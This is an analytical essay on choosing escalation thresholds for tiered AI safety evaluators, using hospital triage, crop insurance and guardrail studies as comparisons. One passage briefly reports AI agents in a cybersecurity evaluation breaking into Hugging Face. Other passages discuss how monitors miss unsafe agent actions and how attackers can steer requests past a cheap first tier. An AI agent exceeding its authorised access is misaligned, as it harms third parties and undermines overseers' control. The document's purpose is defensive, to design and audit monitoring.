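| | Under-triage, all cases | Under-triage, urgent cases | Over-triage, least urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, clear cases | 9.0% | 51.6% | 64.8% |
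| ChatGPT Health, with the four added emergencies | 7.1% | 17.2% | 64.8% |
| Nurses using the index | 3.3% | 34.1% | 50.0% |

The nurses and ChatGPT Health both made most of their worst errors on a group of patients too small to affect the average much. Both also tended towards the middle of the scale, and nurses gave 61.4% of all patients level III. Nurses under-triaged 60.9% of patients who needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour. Most of those under-triaged received level II, one step too low, but 14.1% of all patients who needed such an intervention received level III, IV or V.

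The table doesn't show whether nurses or ChatGPT Health triage better. Sax and colleagues judged nurses with hindsight, and some patients got worse in ways nobody could have predicted on arrival. Ramaswamy and colleagues judged ChatGPT Health only on the information it had. The consequences of under-triage also differ. A patient in a waiting room is close to help, and a nurse may notice a change, while a chatbot's user may be at home alone.

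Nurses miss somewhat different patients than trauma services do. After adjusting for other factors, patients over 80 had a 34% lower risk of under-triage than those under 30, whereas older trauma patients are at much higher risk. Black patients had an 18% higher risk than white patients. People who took insulin or similar diabetes drugs had a 30% higher risk, and many of the under-triaged patients needed sugar for dangerously low blood glucose. A record of such drugs in the patient's notes could prompt a nurse to check blood glucose early.

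### When a fixed rule bypasses triage

Dangerous illnesses are especially hard to triage when they lack their usual symptoms. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) studied 5,929 patients at the same hospitals with one of three conditions: bleeding around the brain, a tear in the aorta, or a major heart attack. Nurses under-triaged 36.7% of them. Only 46% of the patients with bleeding around the brain reported headache as a main complaint, and only 48% of those with a torn aorta reported chest pain. ChatGPT Health's perfect score on torn aortas came from a patient with sudden, tearing chest pain that spread to the back, so it is weak evidence of how well the system would triage the patients nurses find hardest.

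Under-triage delayed care for two of the conditions. For a torn aorta, the order for a scan came 8.9 minutes later, and patients spent 64 minutes longer in the department before admission or transfer. For bleeding around the brain, the scan order came 2.4 minutes later, which may not matter clinically. The order for blood-pressure medicine came 33 minutes later.

For heart attacks, under-triage changed the time to key test orders by less than a minute. All 21 hospitals required nurses to quickly record an electrocardiogram for patients with a possible heart attack. The test took place whatever triage level the nurse chose, so an error in the level was unlikely to delay it. An AI evaluator that sends every force-push to a stronger judge would work the same way.

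Such a rule protects only the patients who trigger it. About 21% of the heart attack patients didn't have chest pain among their main complaints, and some of them could have waited much longer than the typical delay of under a minute.

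## Choosing thresholds for different domains

An electrocardiogram is cheap and takes a few minutes, so a hospital can order one for everyone with chest pain. In other domains, a second check may cost more, catch fewer errors or guard against only trivial harm. The formulas for the two limits cover all these cases, but someone who knows the domain has to supply the numbers.

### What a domain has to supply

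Six things determine how much scrutiny an item deserves:

- **The harm of a miss.** This needs the same unit as the other costs, whether dollars or false alarms.
- **Whether anyone can undo it.** If someone notices the harm and repairs it within the hour, the miss costs little more than the repair.
- **How common unsafe items are.** This isn't in the formulas, but it determines what a first-tier score means in live traffic and how many items reach the next tier.
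- **The cost of a false alarm.** Someone loses a comment, an answer or an afternoon's work.
- **The price of escalation.** Delay counts as well as money.
- **The quality of the next tier.** What matters is its sensitivity and specificity on the items it would actually receive.

The next table applies the formulas to three domains. All the inputs are illustrative.

| | Tone moderation | Urgent medical advice | Irreversible agent actions |
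|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | A rude comment stays up | A patient who needs emergency care waits | An agent destroys data |
| False alarm | A civil comment disappears | A patient makes a needless emergency visit | An engineer has to run a safe command by hand |
| Can anyone undo a miss? | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Cost of a miss | $0.50 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of a false alarm | $0.50 | $1,000 | $5 |
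| Error-cost ratio | 1 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Share of items that are unsafe | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Next tier and its price | LLM judge, $0.012 | Nurse, $20 | Model that reads the whole session, $0.50 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 80%, 90% | 90%, 90% | 80%, 95% |
| **Pass below** | 14% | 0.13% | 0.009% |
| **Block above** | 80% | 8.1% | 0.21% |

The medical figure is based on a one-percentage-point increase in the patient's risk of death from waiting and a value of $10 million per death. The price of the agent's second tier is within the $0.04 to $0.89 per session range in Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), which tested language models as graders of coding agents' work.

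Suppose the first tier gives an item a 3% chance of being unsafe, as it did for the force-push. A confidence gate at 0.9 would pass the item in all three domains. But with the costs in the table, the evaluator should pass the comment, send the patient's case to the nurse and stop the agent.

When the first tier has no information about an item beyond its type, the decision depends on how often items of that type are unsafe. A typical comment has a 5% chance of being rude, so it can pass. The risks for a typical patient and a typical irreversible action both fall in the escalation range. To pass them without a second look, the first tier needs evidence that lowers the odds of danger about eightfold for the patient and elevenfold for the action.

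Making an action reversible can reduce the need for scrutiny more than improving the judge does. If a backup lets the engineer restore the data for $20 of working time, the agent's limits rise to 4.6% and 49%, and an action at 3% can go ahead.

The cost of a false alarm also depends on the setting. If the agent works overnight and a block would waste $500 of work, the limits for an irreversible action become 0.32% and 19%, so the evaluator should escalate the force-push instead of stopping it. If an engineer is at hand and a false alarm costs only $5, a second look can't be worth more than $5, so a $20 specialist review would never be worth its cost.

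A figure of $10,000 per miss may be far too low if the harm can spread. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, describes the incident. If one miss in 10,000 led to an incident costing $100 million, such incidents would add $10,000 to the average cost of a miss. The agent's limits would then fall by about half.

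### Prices and ceilings

The table uses a price policy, in which each error has a cost and the operator chooses the thresholds with the lowest total cost. In a ceiling policy, the operator sets the share of unsafe items it will tolerate missing, then chooses the thresholds that produce the fewest false alarms within that limit. Trauma services use a ceiling policy to set their targets.

*Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) applies a ceiling on missed damage to crop insurance. Insurers in this setting assess claims from photographs that Kenyan maize farmers take on their phones. A first model estimates the probability that a plot is damaged and labels the plot healthy only if that probability is below a threshold. It sends all other plots to a second model, which decides whether drought or weeds caused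 the damage. Because a miss can deny a farmer a payout for a real loss, Hagbe and colleagues required the first model to catch at least 95% of damaged plots, then looked for the highest precision within that limit.

The next table gives their results on 2,616 damaged and 955 healthy plots. The last two columns follow from their counts.

| Threshold | Damage caught | Misses | False alarms | Extra false alarms per miss avoided | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
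|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 83.7% | 426 | 124 | – | 4,384 |
| 0.6 | 93.2% | 178 | 293 | 0.7 | 2,073 |
| 0.5 | 97.8% | 58 | 526 | 1.9 | 1,106 |
| 0.4 | 99.6% | 10 | 720 | 4.0 | 820 |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 3 | 849 | 18 | 879 |

Of these five thresholds, 0.5 meets the ceiling with the fewest false alarms. Choosing it makes sense only if a miss is between 1.9 and 4 times as bad as a false alarm. Hagbe and colleagues call a wrongly denied claim "categorically worse" than a needless review, which suggests a higher ratio. At a ratio of 10, the threshold should be 0.4. So a requirement that sounds strict, such as 95%, can be more lenient than its designers' own view of the harm would justify.

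The implied ratio also changes with the share of damaged plots, which was 73% here. Suppose that only 5% of plots were damaged and the model caught the same share of them at each threshold. Moving from 0.6 to 0.5 would then cause about 100 false alarms per miss avoided, even though nobody had decided that a farmer's loss mattered fifty times as much as before. A price policy would relax the threshold in this case. It also allows very different harms to be compared within one budget, and it doesn't treat 94.9% as a failure and 95.1% as a success.

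But a defender of ceilings could welcome this result, because under a ceiling a farmer with a ruined crop has the same chance of a payout whether the neighbours had a good year or a bad one. Under a price policy, that chance falls when damage is rare, because saving each payout then requires more needless reviews. Outsiders can also audit a ceiling more easily, and people who disagree about the value of a harm may still agree on how often to tolerate it.

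A limit on misses must be paired with a limit on false alarms, because a model could meet the first by flagging everything. Hagbe and colleagues therefore also required the first model to recognise at least 40% of healthy plots. They warn that if it must also recognise at least 99% of damaged plots, very few versions of the model, or none, might meet both conditions.

Their system shows how much a ceiling can reduce the savings from using two models. With clean photographs, the first model sent 85.6% of plots to the second, so only about one plot in seven skipped the second model. After they added sensor noise to the first model's images, it sent 96.8%. In another run of the same test, the share rose from 86.4% to 92.6%. The system still caught more than 97% of the damage both times, but it lost most of the savings in the first run and nearly half in the second.

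Sending a plot to the second model also carried a risk. That model has no "healthy" label, so it classified all 526 false alarms as drought or weeds. A second tier can correct false alarms only if it can clear the items it receives.

Hagbe and colleagues also met the ceiling with an ordinary single-stage classifier by lowering its threshold. On clean images, it caught 96.5% of the damage and recognised 62% of healthy plots, while the two-tier system recognised 45% at 0.5. They point out that the single-stage classifier's drought diagnoses got worse on degraded images, whereas the second model in their two-tier system always received clean ones.

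### The objection that the costs are invented

Every threshold implies a ratio of error costs, even if nobody has written it down. This is the usual reply to critics, who may reasonably distrust a threshold that depends on something nobody has measured, such as the cost of a rude comment. With the other figures in the three-domain table held fixed, the lower-limit formula can be solved for the cost of a miss that a given threshold implies. An operator who uses a gate at 0.9 everywhere is acting as if a rude comment cost about $0.70, a missed emergency about $1,200 and a destroyed database about $9. The first figure is plausible, but few people would defend the other two.

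Leaving costs out doesn't avoid the problem, but that doesn't show that any particular figure is right. It is better to test a figure by changing it and seeing whether the decision changes. For an agent action with a 3% chance of being unsafe, the evaluator should pass it if a miss costs less than about $31, escalate it between $31 and about $685, and stop it above that. If a miss would lose data, the operator doesn't need to know whether the data is worth $5,000 or $50,000, because the evaluator should stop the action in either case.

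The medical example is much more sensitive to the cost of a miss. For a typical patient, who has a 1% chance of needing emergency care, the evaluator should let the patient wait if a miss costs $10,000, escalate to the nurse if it costs $100,000, and send the patient to the emergency department without asking the nurse if it costs $1 million. This range is realistic because the trauma studies left the harm of a miss uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

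A price policy therefore suits tone moderation, where errors are small and frequent enough to learn from. A ceiling is easier to justify for urgent medical advice, where a service might agree on a tolerable share of missed emergencies long before it agreed on how heavily to weigh each one. The service should still work out the ratio that its ceiling implies, as the crop example shows.

Neither policy is easy to apply to irreversible agent actions using a score. First-tier judges can't reliably tell a 0.009% risk from a 0.05% risk, and a ceiling on such rare errors is hard to verify, as the next section discusses. Sending every action of a given type to a second judge, or requiring a backup before the action, avoids relying on such small probabilities.

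### Systems that guard against false alarms

Some designers have good reason to worry more about false alarms. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a two-tier filter for Chinese legal and compliance questions. Someone who asks whether posting radical slogans abroad is a crime may use the same words as someone planning to post them, but a compliance service has to answer the question.

The filter's first tier is a quick statistical classifier, which escalates to a 322-million-parameter model when its confidence is below a threshold. Chen chose the threshold that minimised total error cost while keeping the average delay under a limit. Each error adds one point to that cost, and a false alarm adds a further penalty of more than one point. A false alarm therefore counts more than twice as much as a miss, although Chen doesn't give the exact penalty.

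On 607 unseen questions, the larger model on its own flagged 1 of 238 legitimate ones (0.4%) and missed 6 of 369 violations (1.6%). Before training on such questions, it had flagged 85 of the 238 (35.7%). Training therefore produced most of the improvement, before any threshold was applied.

In a test on 635 questions with stored first-tier results, a gate at 0.7 escalated 8% of the questions and produced six false alarms. A gate at 0.8 escalated 34%, with no false alarms and two fewer misses. Preventing those eight errors took about 160 more escalations, which is worthwhile if the second tier is a small model on the same premises but not if a lawyer has to review each question.

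These low error rates don't carry over to other subjects. In a broader Chinese safety test, even a version Chen had trained on some general questions flagged 19.8% of safe items. An operator who saw only the 0.4% figure would badly underestimate the refusals outside compliance work.

Kramár and colleagues scored Google's detectors for cyberattack requests to Gemini using separate weights for two kinds of false alarm. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, misses had a weight of 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions had a weight of 2. They accept flagging an occasional security question that looks like an attack, but want almost never to flag an ordinary user. Their score gives the least protection to people who ask suspicious-sounding questions, the group that Chen's filter protects.

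Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it after seeing extremely high miss rates. For the type of detector they selected, the change in weights lowered the miss rate on short attack requests from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised the false alarm rate on ordinary short requests from 0.2% to 0.7%. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, this adds about 600 false alarms for each extra attack caught. At that frequency, the old weights imply that a miss is as bad as about 200 false alarms and the new ones about 1,000, so only the new weights justify the trade.

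They also tried a score with hard limits on the false-alarm rate, but found it too confusing because a tiny change in a detector can turn a good score into a very bad one. Weights avoid these jumps, but they don't guarantee that any error rate stays below a chosen level.

### One margin across several domains

Developers often use one escalation margin for every domain. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests how well that works. Its pipeline first applies simple text patterns, then a lightweight classifier, and escalates to a neural network if the classifier's score falls within a set margin of its cut-off. The table compares margins of 0.05 and 0.15. The last row covers attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, drawn from sources the lightweight classifier wasn't trained on.

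| Task | F1 at 0.05 | F1 at 0.15 | Delay at 0.05 | Delay at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.990 | 0.990 | 2.9 ms | 2.9 ms |
| Hate speech | 0.866 | 0.870 | 40 ms | 46 ms |
| Toxicity | 0.773 | 0.797 | 59 ms | 75 ms |
| Unfamiliar attacks | 0.478 | 0.573 | 39 ms | 43 ms |

The wider margin made almost no difference for personal data and hate speech, but on toxicity it escalated 99.5% of items. Only about 8% of those items were toxic, and the classifier's best cut-off was 0.15 instead of the usual 0.5. A margin of 0.15 on either side covers every score from 0 to 0.30, where nearly all the items scored, so a setting that looked moderate made the tiered system run both models on almost everything.

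Even the wider margin, which escalated too much in another domain, was too narrow for unfamiliar attacks. The pipeline passed 1,910 of 3,196 attacks (60%), mostly because the low-compute classifier classified them as harmless with high confidence. The neural network alone missed only about 2.5%, though its training may have included similar attacks.

Majhi and colleagues recommend a separate margin for each task. But they chose their cut-offs to maximise F1, and separate margins chosen the same way would still not reflect how serious each kind of error is. A platform for adults and one for children could have identical F1 curves and still need different cut-offs.

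The harm each type of error causes can also differ within a single task. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) divide their test of personal-data detection by setting. They treat missed personal data as the worse error in banking, recruitment and customer support, and false alarms as more disruptive in casual chats, where such data is usually absent. A developer could use one detector in both kinds of setting, but the thresholds should differ.

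### Severity scores that can serve any threshold

A provider who sells an evaluator to many customers can't know every customer's error costs. Apollo Research, which studies the safety of AI agents, argues that the evaluator should therefore return a severity score from 1 to 10 instead of a verdict of "safe" or "dangerous". One customer can then review everything above 4 and another only what scores 8 or more, without anyone retraining the evaluator. The argument concerns reviews after an agent has finished its work, when scores can be used to rank sessions but not to prevent harm.

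Setting thresholds by domain works only if scores mean the same thing from one judge to the next. Apollo Research tested 16 models as judges on 2,904 coding sessions into which it had inserted failures. In one session, an agent assigned to fix a bug ran a full production process and made changes that were hard to reverse. The reference score was 8, but the models' scores ranged from 2 to 7. In another, an agent saved a website token that was public by design. The reference score was 2, and the models scored it from 1 to 8.

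A customer who reviews every session scored 7 or above would therefore see only the production failure with some judges, both sessions with another, and neither with several. Changing the judge can change which sessions get reviewed, even if the threshold setting stays the same. Averaging scores from different companies' judges reduced these errors more than running the same judge repeatedly. The reference scores also came from language models, though Apollo Research's staff agreed with 99 of the 100 they checked by hand.

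A severity score also leaves out the probability that the failure is real, which the formulas need. It estimates only how bad the failure would be. A 1% chance of losing a database may deserve more scrutiny than a 60% chance of an untidy file, and a single score can't distinguish these cases. An 8 also isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4. An operator would have to assign a cost to each level, then multiply it by a separate probability.

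### The price of escalating too much

An operator who is unsure about the costs can make safety worse by escalating every doubtful case, because reviewers may not be able to keep up. For example, suppose a medical service receives 10,000 questions a day and escalates 5% of them to nurses who can review 600. If a change in the questions raises that share to 8%, the backlog grows by 200 cases a day and reaches 1,400 after a week. If the nurses work in order of arrival, a new case then waits more than two days, which is as bad as a miss for a patient with a heart attack.

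Such a surge can start without anyone changing the threshold. When the crop photographs were noisy, the first model recognised fewer healthy plots and sent more of them on. An operator needs a plan for a full queue, such as reviewing the cases with the highest escalation benefit first and sending patients with alarming symptoms straight to emergency care.

Reviewers may also get worse when they are busy. Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. If a heavy workload cut the nurses' sensitivity from 90% to 50%, the medical escalation range would shrink from 0.13%–8.1% to 0.24%–1.7%. Many cases that an unhurried nurse could have reviewed should then go directly to the emergency department, which also has queues.

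If the last tier is a model that can refuse, too much suspicion keeps people with legitimate requests from getting answers. Kramár and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as the judge, flagged 0.3% of ordinary short requests but 14% of legitimate security questions. At those rates, an ordinary user would trigger a false alarm about once in 330 requests, while a security analyst who asked 20 questions a day would trigger nearly three a day.

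## Testing whether a threshold keeps misses low

The thresholds above depend on estimates of how often each tier errs and how common unsafe items are. If those estimates are wrong, an evaluator can pass many more unsafe items than its designers intended without anyone noticing. Labelled data can put a limit on the error rate, but the limit has to cover misses specifically, and it holds only while new items resemble the labelled ones.

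### Calibrating a threshold with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues developed a method that several later papers on LLM judges build on. Their system compares pairs of responses, with a guarantee that when it gives a verdict, people will agree at least as often as the user requires, say 90% of the time.

The method needs a confidence score that tracks human agreement. Jung and colleagues get one from "simulated annotators". They show the judge five choices that one real person made between responses, then ask it which of two new responses is better. They repeat this with examples from four other people and average the probabilities. If the five runs give response A probabilities of 95%, 90%, 80%, 75% and 60%, the judge picks A with 80% confidence. With GPT-4 as the judge on one chat benchmark, simulated annotators cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 21.7 to 9.5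 percentage points.

The threshold then comes from 500 comparisons that people have labelled:

1. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and find the labelled comparisons on which the judge is at least that confident.
2. Count the judge's disagreements with people on those comparisons, and calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement, with 90% confidence.
3. If the upper limit is no more than 10%, lower the threshold slightly and repeat.
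4. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

If 200 comparisons qualify at some threshold, the judge can disagree with people on at most 14 of them, or 7%. The three-point gap between that and the 10% limit is a margin for luck. Stopping at the first failure also matters, because an operator who tried hundreds of thresholds and kept the most convenient one would probably pick one that had passed by chance.

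In a cascade, each judge has its own threshold, and if no judge is confident about an item, the item gets no verdict. The table shows results for comparing summaries of online posts, over 1,000 random splits of the data. The cascades ran from Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. These models are old, but the statistics work the same way with any judge.

| Method | Comparisons judged | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
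|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| Cascade with a plain gate at 0.9 | 64.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold fitted to the labels with no margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The plain gate at 0.9 confidence never reached 90% agreement, because the judges were overconfident. Fitting the threshold to the labels without a margin met the target about half the time, as expected. The tested thresholds met it in about nine runs out of ten, as the method is designed to do.

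They also left 44% of the comparisons without a verdict. Many of these may have had no clear answer. In a separate test on chat responses, people agreed with one another 81.5% of the time on comparisons the system declined and 90.2% on those it judged. But a safety evaluator can't leave a command or request undecided, so a person would have to rule on any it declined to judge, or the evaluator would have to block them.

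### Later versions

Much of the later work aims to accept more verdicts without collecting more labels. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) ask the judge about each pair in both orders and average the answers, so that a bias towards the first response lowers its confidence. With a 70-billion-parameter judge and a 10% limit on errors, they accepted 54% of the comparisons in one benchmark. Their version of the earlier method accepted 17%, but it was limited by using only three levels of confidence.

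In exchange, SCOPE gives a weaker guarantee. Its limit holds on average across the calibration sets an operator might draw, so any one set can produce a threshold that breaks it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety data that Hossain and colleagues used, SCOPE let two smaller judges settle only 14% and 20% of comparisons within the 10% limit. A gate held to that standard would send most safety comparisons to the next tier.

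*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) replaces the simulated annotators with a trained confidence estimator and reports that the cascade then met its agreement target more reliably on all four datasets tested. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) deals with judges that choose among many options, where probability spreads thinly and higher confidence no longer reliably means more agreement. That could be a problem for a judge that grades severity from 1 to 10.

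*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a two-stage judge that first checks an answer from memory, then searches the web and tries again if it is unsure. The researchers prove that the error limit holds for any pair of thresholds chosen in advance. Searching many pairs for the best one weakens the limit, so they also give a stricter version that divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of pairs.

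### What an average guarantee leaves out

All these guarantees cover agreement or error over every item the evaluator accepts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are unsafe, and an evaluator passes 50 of them and gets everything else right. It agrees with people on 9,950 items, or 99.5%, while missing half of the unsafe ones. An evaluator that passed all 10,000 items would still agree with them on 99%.

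Other guarantees have the same gap. Pona and colleagues' guarantee covers either the number of escalations or a measure of overall performance such as accuracy. *CORA* (2026) limits the expected rate of harmful actions by agents that operate phone apps. If the rate is an average over all proposed actions and one in 100 is harmful, an agent could carry out every harmful action and still meet a 1% limit.

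A calibration set drawn at random from such traffic also contains little information about misses. Among 500 items, about five would be unsafe. Even if the evaluator caught all five, its true miss rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

### A guarantee on unsafe items alone

The remedy is to calibrate on unsafe items only. Once a service has chosen its ceiling on misses, it can work out how many unsafe examples it needs. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching every one of *n* examples would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 59. So if an evaluator catches all 59, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of unsafe items like these. In general,

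n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

where α is the ceiling and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong.

| Ceiling on the miss rate | Unsafe examples needed, with none missed | Random items to label if 1 in 1,000 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 59,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 3 million |

At a minute per item, labelling 59,000 items would take a person almost 1,000 hours. To allow one miss under the 5% ceiling, an operator needs 93 unsafe examples instead of 59. Medical datasets can also contain too few cases of a rare disease. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes one with only 31 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer, fewer than the 59 this method needs.

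The operator can also use the examples to set the threshold, placing it just low enough to escalate or block the least suspicious-looking of the 59. The first tier must not have trained on these examples. Setting the threshold this way limits how many unsafe items the first tier passes without escalating, but the second tier can still pass some of the ones it receives. To limit the misses of the whole evaluator, the operator has to run both tiers on the examples. If the operator also searches 10,000 pairs of limits for the best one, the correction that Badshah and colleagues use raises the number of examples required from 59 to 238.

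*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) applies a guaranteed ceiling on the miss rate to the way companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous proteins. Fewer than 1% of real orders are hazardous, so Hasan used 200 known toxins and 400 harmless proteins. Including a higher share of hazards is legitimate because the miss rate is calculated only from hazardous items. With about 55 hazards left for calibration, the lowest ceiling Hasan could certify was about 1.8%, and certifying 0.1% would require 999 hazards.

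That is a third of the 2,995 in the table because Hasan's guarantee, like SCOPE's, holds only on average over calibration sets. Under that guarantee, 19 unsafe examples are enough for a 5% ceiling, but there is about a 38% chance that the resulting threshold misses more than 5%. An operator who will calibrate once and rely on the result for months should prefer 59 examples.

Hasan tested a screening method on unfamiliar families of organisms. When the method used only similarity to known toxins, it kept misses within the set limit by flagging every harmless protein. Adding a panel of five language models and a comparison of the written descriptions reduced false alarms to zero for nine of the ten families.

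### Looking for misses among the fast exits

The hardest requirement to meet is that the unsafe examples resemble the unsafe items in live traffic. The easiest source of examples is the evaluator's record of what it blocked, but that record omits the items it missed. When the first tier confidently passes something unsafe, the item doesn't appear in the escalation log either. An operator who studied only escalated items could therefore conclude that the evaluator hardly ever misses anything.

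Norway's trauma registry has the same difficulty with patients whom no trauma team met. Ringdal and colleagues publish a hospital's under-triage rate only if the hospital searched systematically for such patients. A check at eight hospitals found that the registry contained every eligible patient whom a team had met but only 92.2% of eligible patients overall, so all the missing patients were ones whom no team had met. If teams at those hospitals met about 89% of registered patients, as they did nationally in 2023, the registry was missing more than 40% of the eligible patients whom no team had met.

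Better detection can also make a service look worse. Ringdal and colleagues think improved identification of severely injured patients helps explain an apparent rise in mortality. An operator who starts looking for misses should likewise expect the measured miss rate to go up.

A simple audit could work as follows:

1. Software picks items at random from everything the evaluator handled, giving each item a known chance of selection that is never zero.
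2. It picks more heavily from groups where misses seem likely, such as "safe" verdicts with scores just below the lower limit.
3. Reviewers judge the selected items without seeing the earlier verdicts, and a second reviewer checks each item that the first calls unsafe.
4. The operator divides the number of unsafe items found in each group by the chance of selection in that group.

The next table applies this to an invented month with a million items.

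| Group | Items | Reviewed | Unsafe items found | Estimated unsafe items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast exit, low score | 900,000 | 9,000 (1 in 100) | 2 | 200 |
| Fast exit, suspicious | 50,000 | 5,000 (1 in 10) | 15 | 150 |
| Escalated, then passed | 45,000 | 4,500 (1 in 10) | 5 | 50 |
| Blocked | 5,000 | 1,000 (1 in 5) | 120 | 600 |

The first three rows total about 400 misses, and the evaluator caught about 600 unsafe items, so its miss rate is 40%. Without step 4, the operator would compare 22 misses with 120 catches and report a miss rate of 15%. The raw counts understate the miss rate because reviewers saw one in five of the blocked items but only one in 100 of the low-scoring fast exits, where half of the misses were.

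The estimate is still rough. The reviewers found two unsafe items among 9,000, so the whole group could plausibly contain anywhere from about 24 to 720, and the miss rate could be between roughly 27% and 61% even if the other rows are exact. If the reviewers had found none, the group could still have contained about 300. To narrow the range, the operator could have a different cheap model score the low-scoring group and sample more heavily where the two models disagree. Every item must still have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a group that nobody reviews.

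Reviewers' errors matter more when unsafe items are so rare. A reviewer who wrongly flags one in 1,000 safe items as unsafe would report about nine false misses among those 9,000, several times the number of real ones. The second check in step 3 removes most of these. It doesn't find misses that the first reviewer overlooked, so the operator should also plant some known unsafe items in the sample and count how many the reviewers catch.

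An AI judge would be a far cheaper reviewer, but it could repeat the evaluator's mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that all nine of its judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items in a test of reading and inference, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. An audit by AI alone could therefore find no misses because the auditor passed the same unsafe items as the evaluator. People should review at least part of the sample, and reports of actual harm, such as deleted data, provide a check that doesn't depend on any judge.

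Running the second tier on the 17 misses found among the fast exits would also show how many a lower threshold could have prevented. If the second tier passes most of them too, the operator needs a different second tier.

### When the traffic changes

All the guarantees assume that new items come from the same source as the calibration data. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on responses from one group of chatbots and judging responses from another. Their method still met its target in more than 90% of runs.

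New kinds of content are a harder test. For each family of organisms, Hasan calibrated the system without that family and then screened its toxins. The system missed none, but allowing for the change in the data raised the 5% ceiling on the miss rate to between 24% and 49%. Missing none is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each family had only 5 to 29 toxins, and catching all 29 is still compatible with a miss rate of nearly 10%.

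Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, show how a change in the requests can also distort the evaluation of a safety system. They studied routers that choose which of several chatbots should answer a request, to avoid harmful answers. Evaluations usually compare a router with the best single chatbot. Bhatti and Vaddina point out that one major benchmark picks that chatbot using the test results, which nobody has when deploying a system. They compared this choice with one made using only training data.

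Their main data cover 44 models and 393 harmful requests in seven categories. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer when training excluded the test categories.

| Models to choose from | Best single model, chosen in hindsight | Best single model, chosen on training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

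The router looks clearly worse than a single model by the first standard and slightly better by the second. The gap between the two standards was 4.3 to 11.3 percentage points here, but only 0.3 to 3.0 points when Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, so that training and test data shared categories. Routing contributed little to the router's small lead, since the router usually sent every request to the same model. In the median case, it only tied with the single model by the second standard.

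When training and test requests were split at random, the router's scores ranked a request that would draw a harmful answer above one that wouldn't about 86% of the time. On unfamiliar categories, this fell to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. These routers choose between chatbots rather than between judges, but a first tier that has learned the typical wording of each harmful category could lose accuracy in the same way. Training a router for unfamiliar data, as RACER does, may help.

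The size of the effect is uncertain. Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the comparison on seven safety datasets, and only three passed the test they had set in advance. In the main dataset, much of the effect came from 100 requests about copyright. The result also depends on which AI judges are used. With 44 models, the gap was 11.3 points when a harmful label from either of two judges was enough, but 1.2 points when only one of those judges was used.

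Bhatti and Vaddina recommend four steps:

- Say in advance which groups of requests the test will hold out.
- Choose the baseline on training data and then freeze it.
- Report any hindsight comparison separately.
- Publish the results for each request, so that others can rescore them.

Testers of a tiered evaluator should fix both limits before the test and hold out whole categories, such as every command that rewrites a repository's history. They should also count false alarms. The least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model, which a score based only on harm would not show.

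People can also change the traffic on purpose by steering harmful requests towards the cheap tier, and a guarantee calibrated on ordinary traffic doesn't cover this.

### Where the comparison with triage breaks down

A miss rate of 1% on past traffic could become much higher within days, because a person who wants a harmful answer can keep trying until something gets through, then tell others what worked. The operator therefore has to repeat the audit often enough to notice an increase. Miss rates in hospital trauma triage are more stable because patients' injuries don't change in response to the criteria for calling a trauma team. A hospital that misses 10% of severe head injuries this year can expect to miss about as many next year unless its patients or procedures change.

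AI evaluators are also more likely than nurses and ambulance crews to share the same mistakes. Nurses and ambulance crews have different training and experience, so one may notice a danger that another overlooks. Thousands of evaluators may run the same model, and if it misreads "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push, all of them will make that mistake on the same day. A software update can cause new misses just as quickly, so the operator should recalibrate after every change to a model or its instructions.

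AI evaluators are easier to test on past cases than hospital triage criteria, because a stored request or command can contain all the information that was available to the first tier. Researchers can apply new triage criteria to old patient records, as the Swiss study of alarm criteria did, but the records lack anything that nobody measured at the time. An operator who is allowed to keep requests and commands can run last month's known misses through a new threshold before it goes live and count how many it would have escalated.
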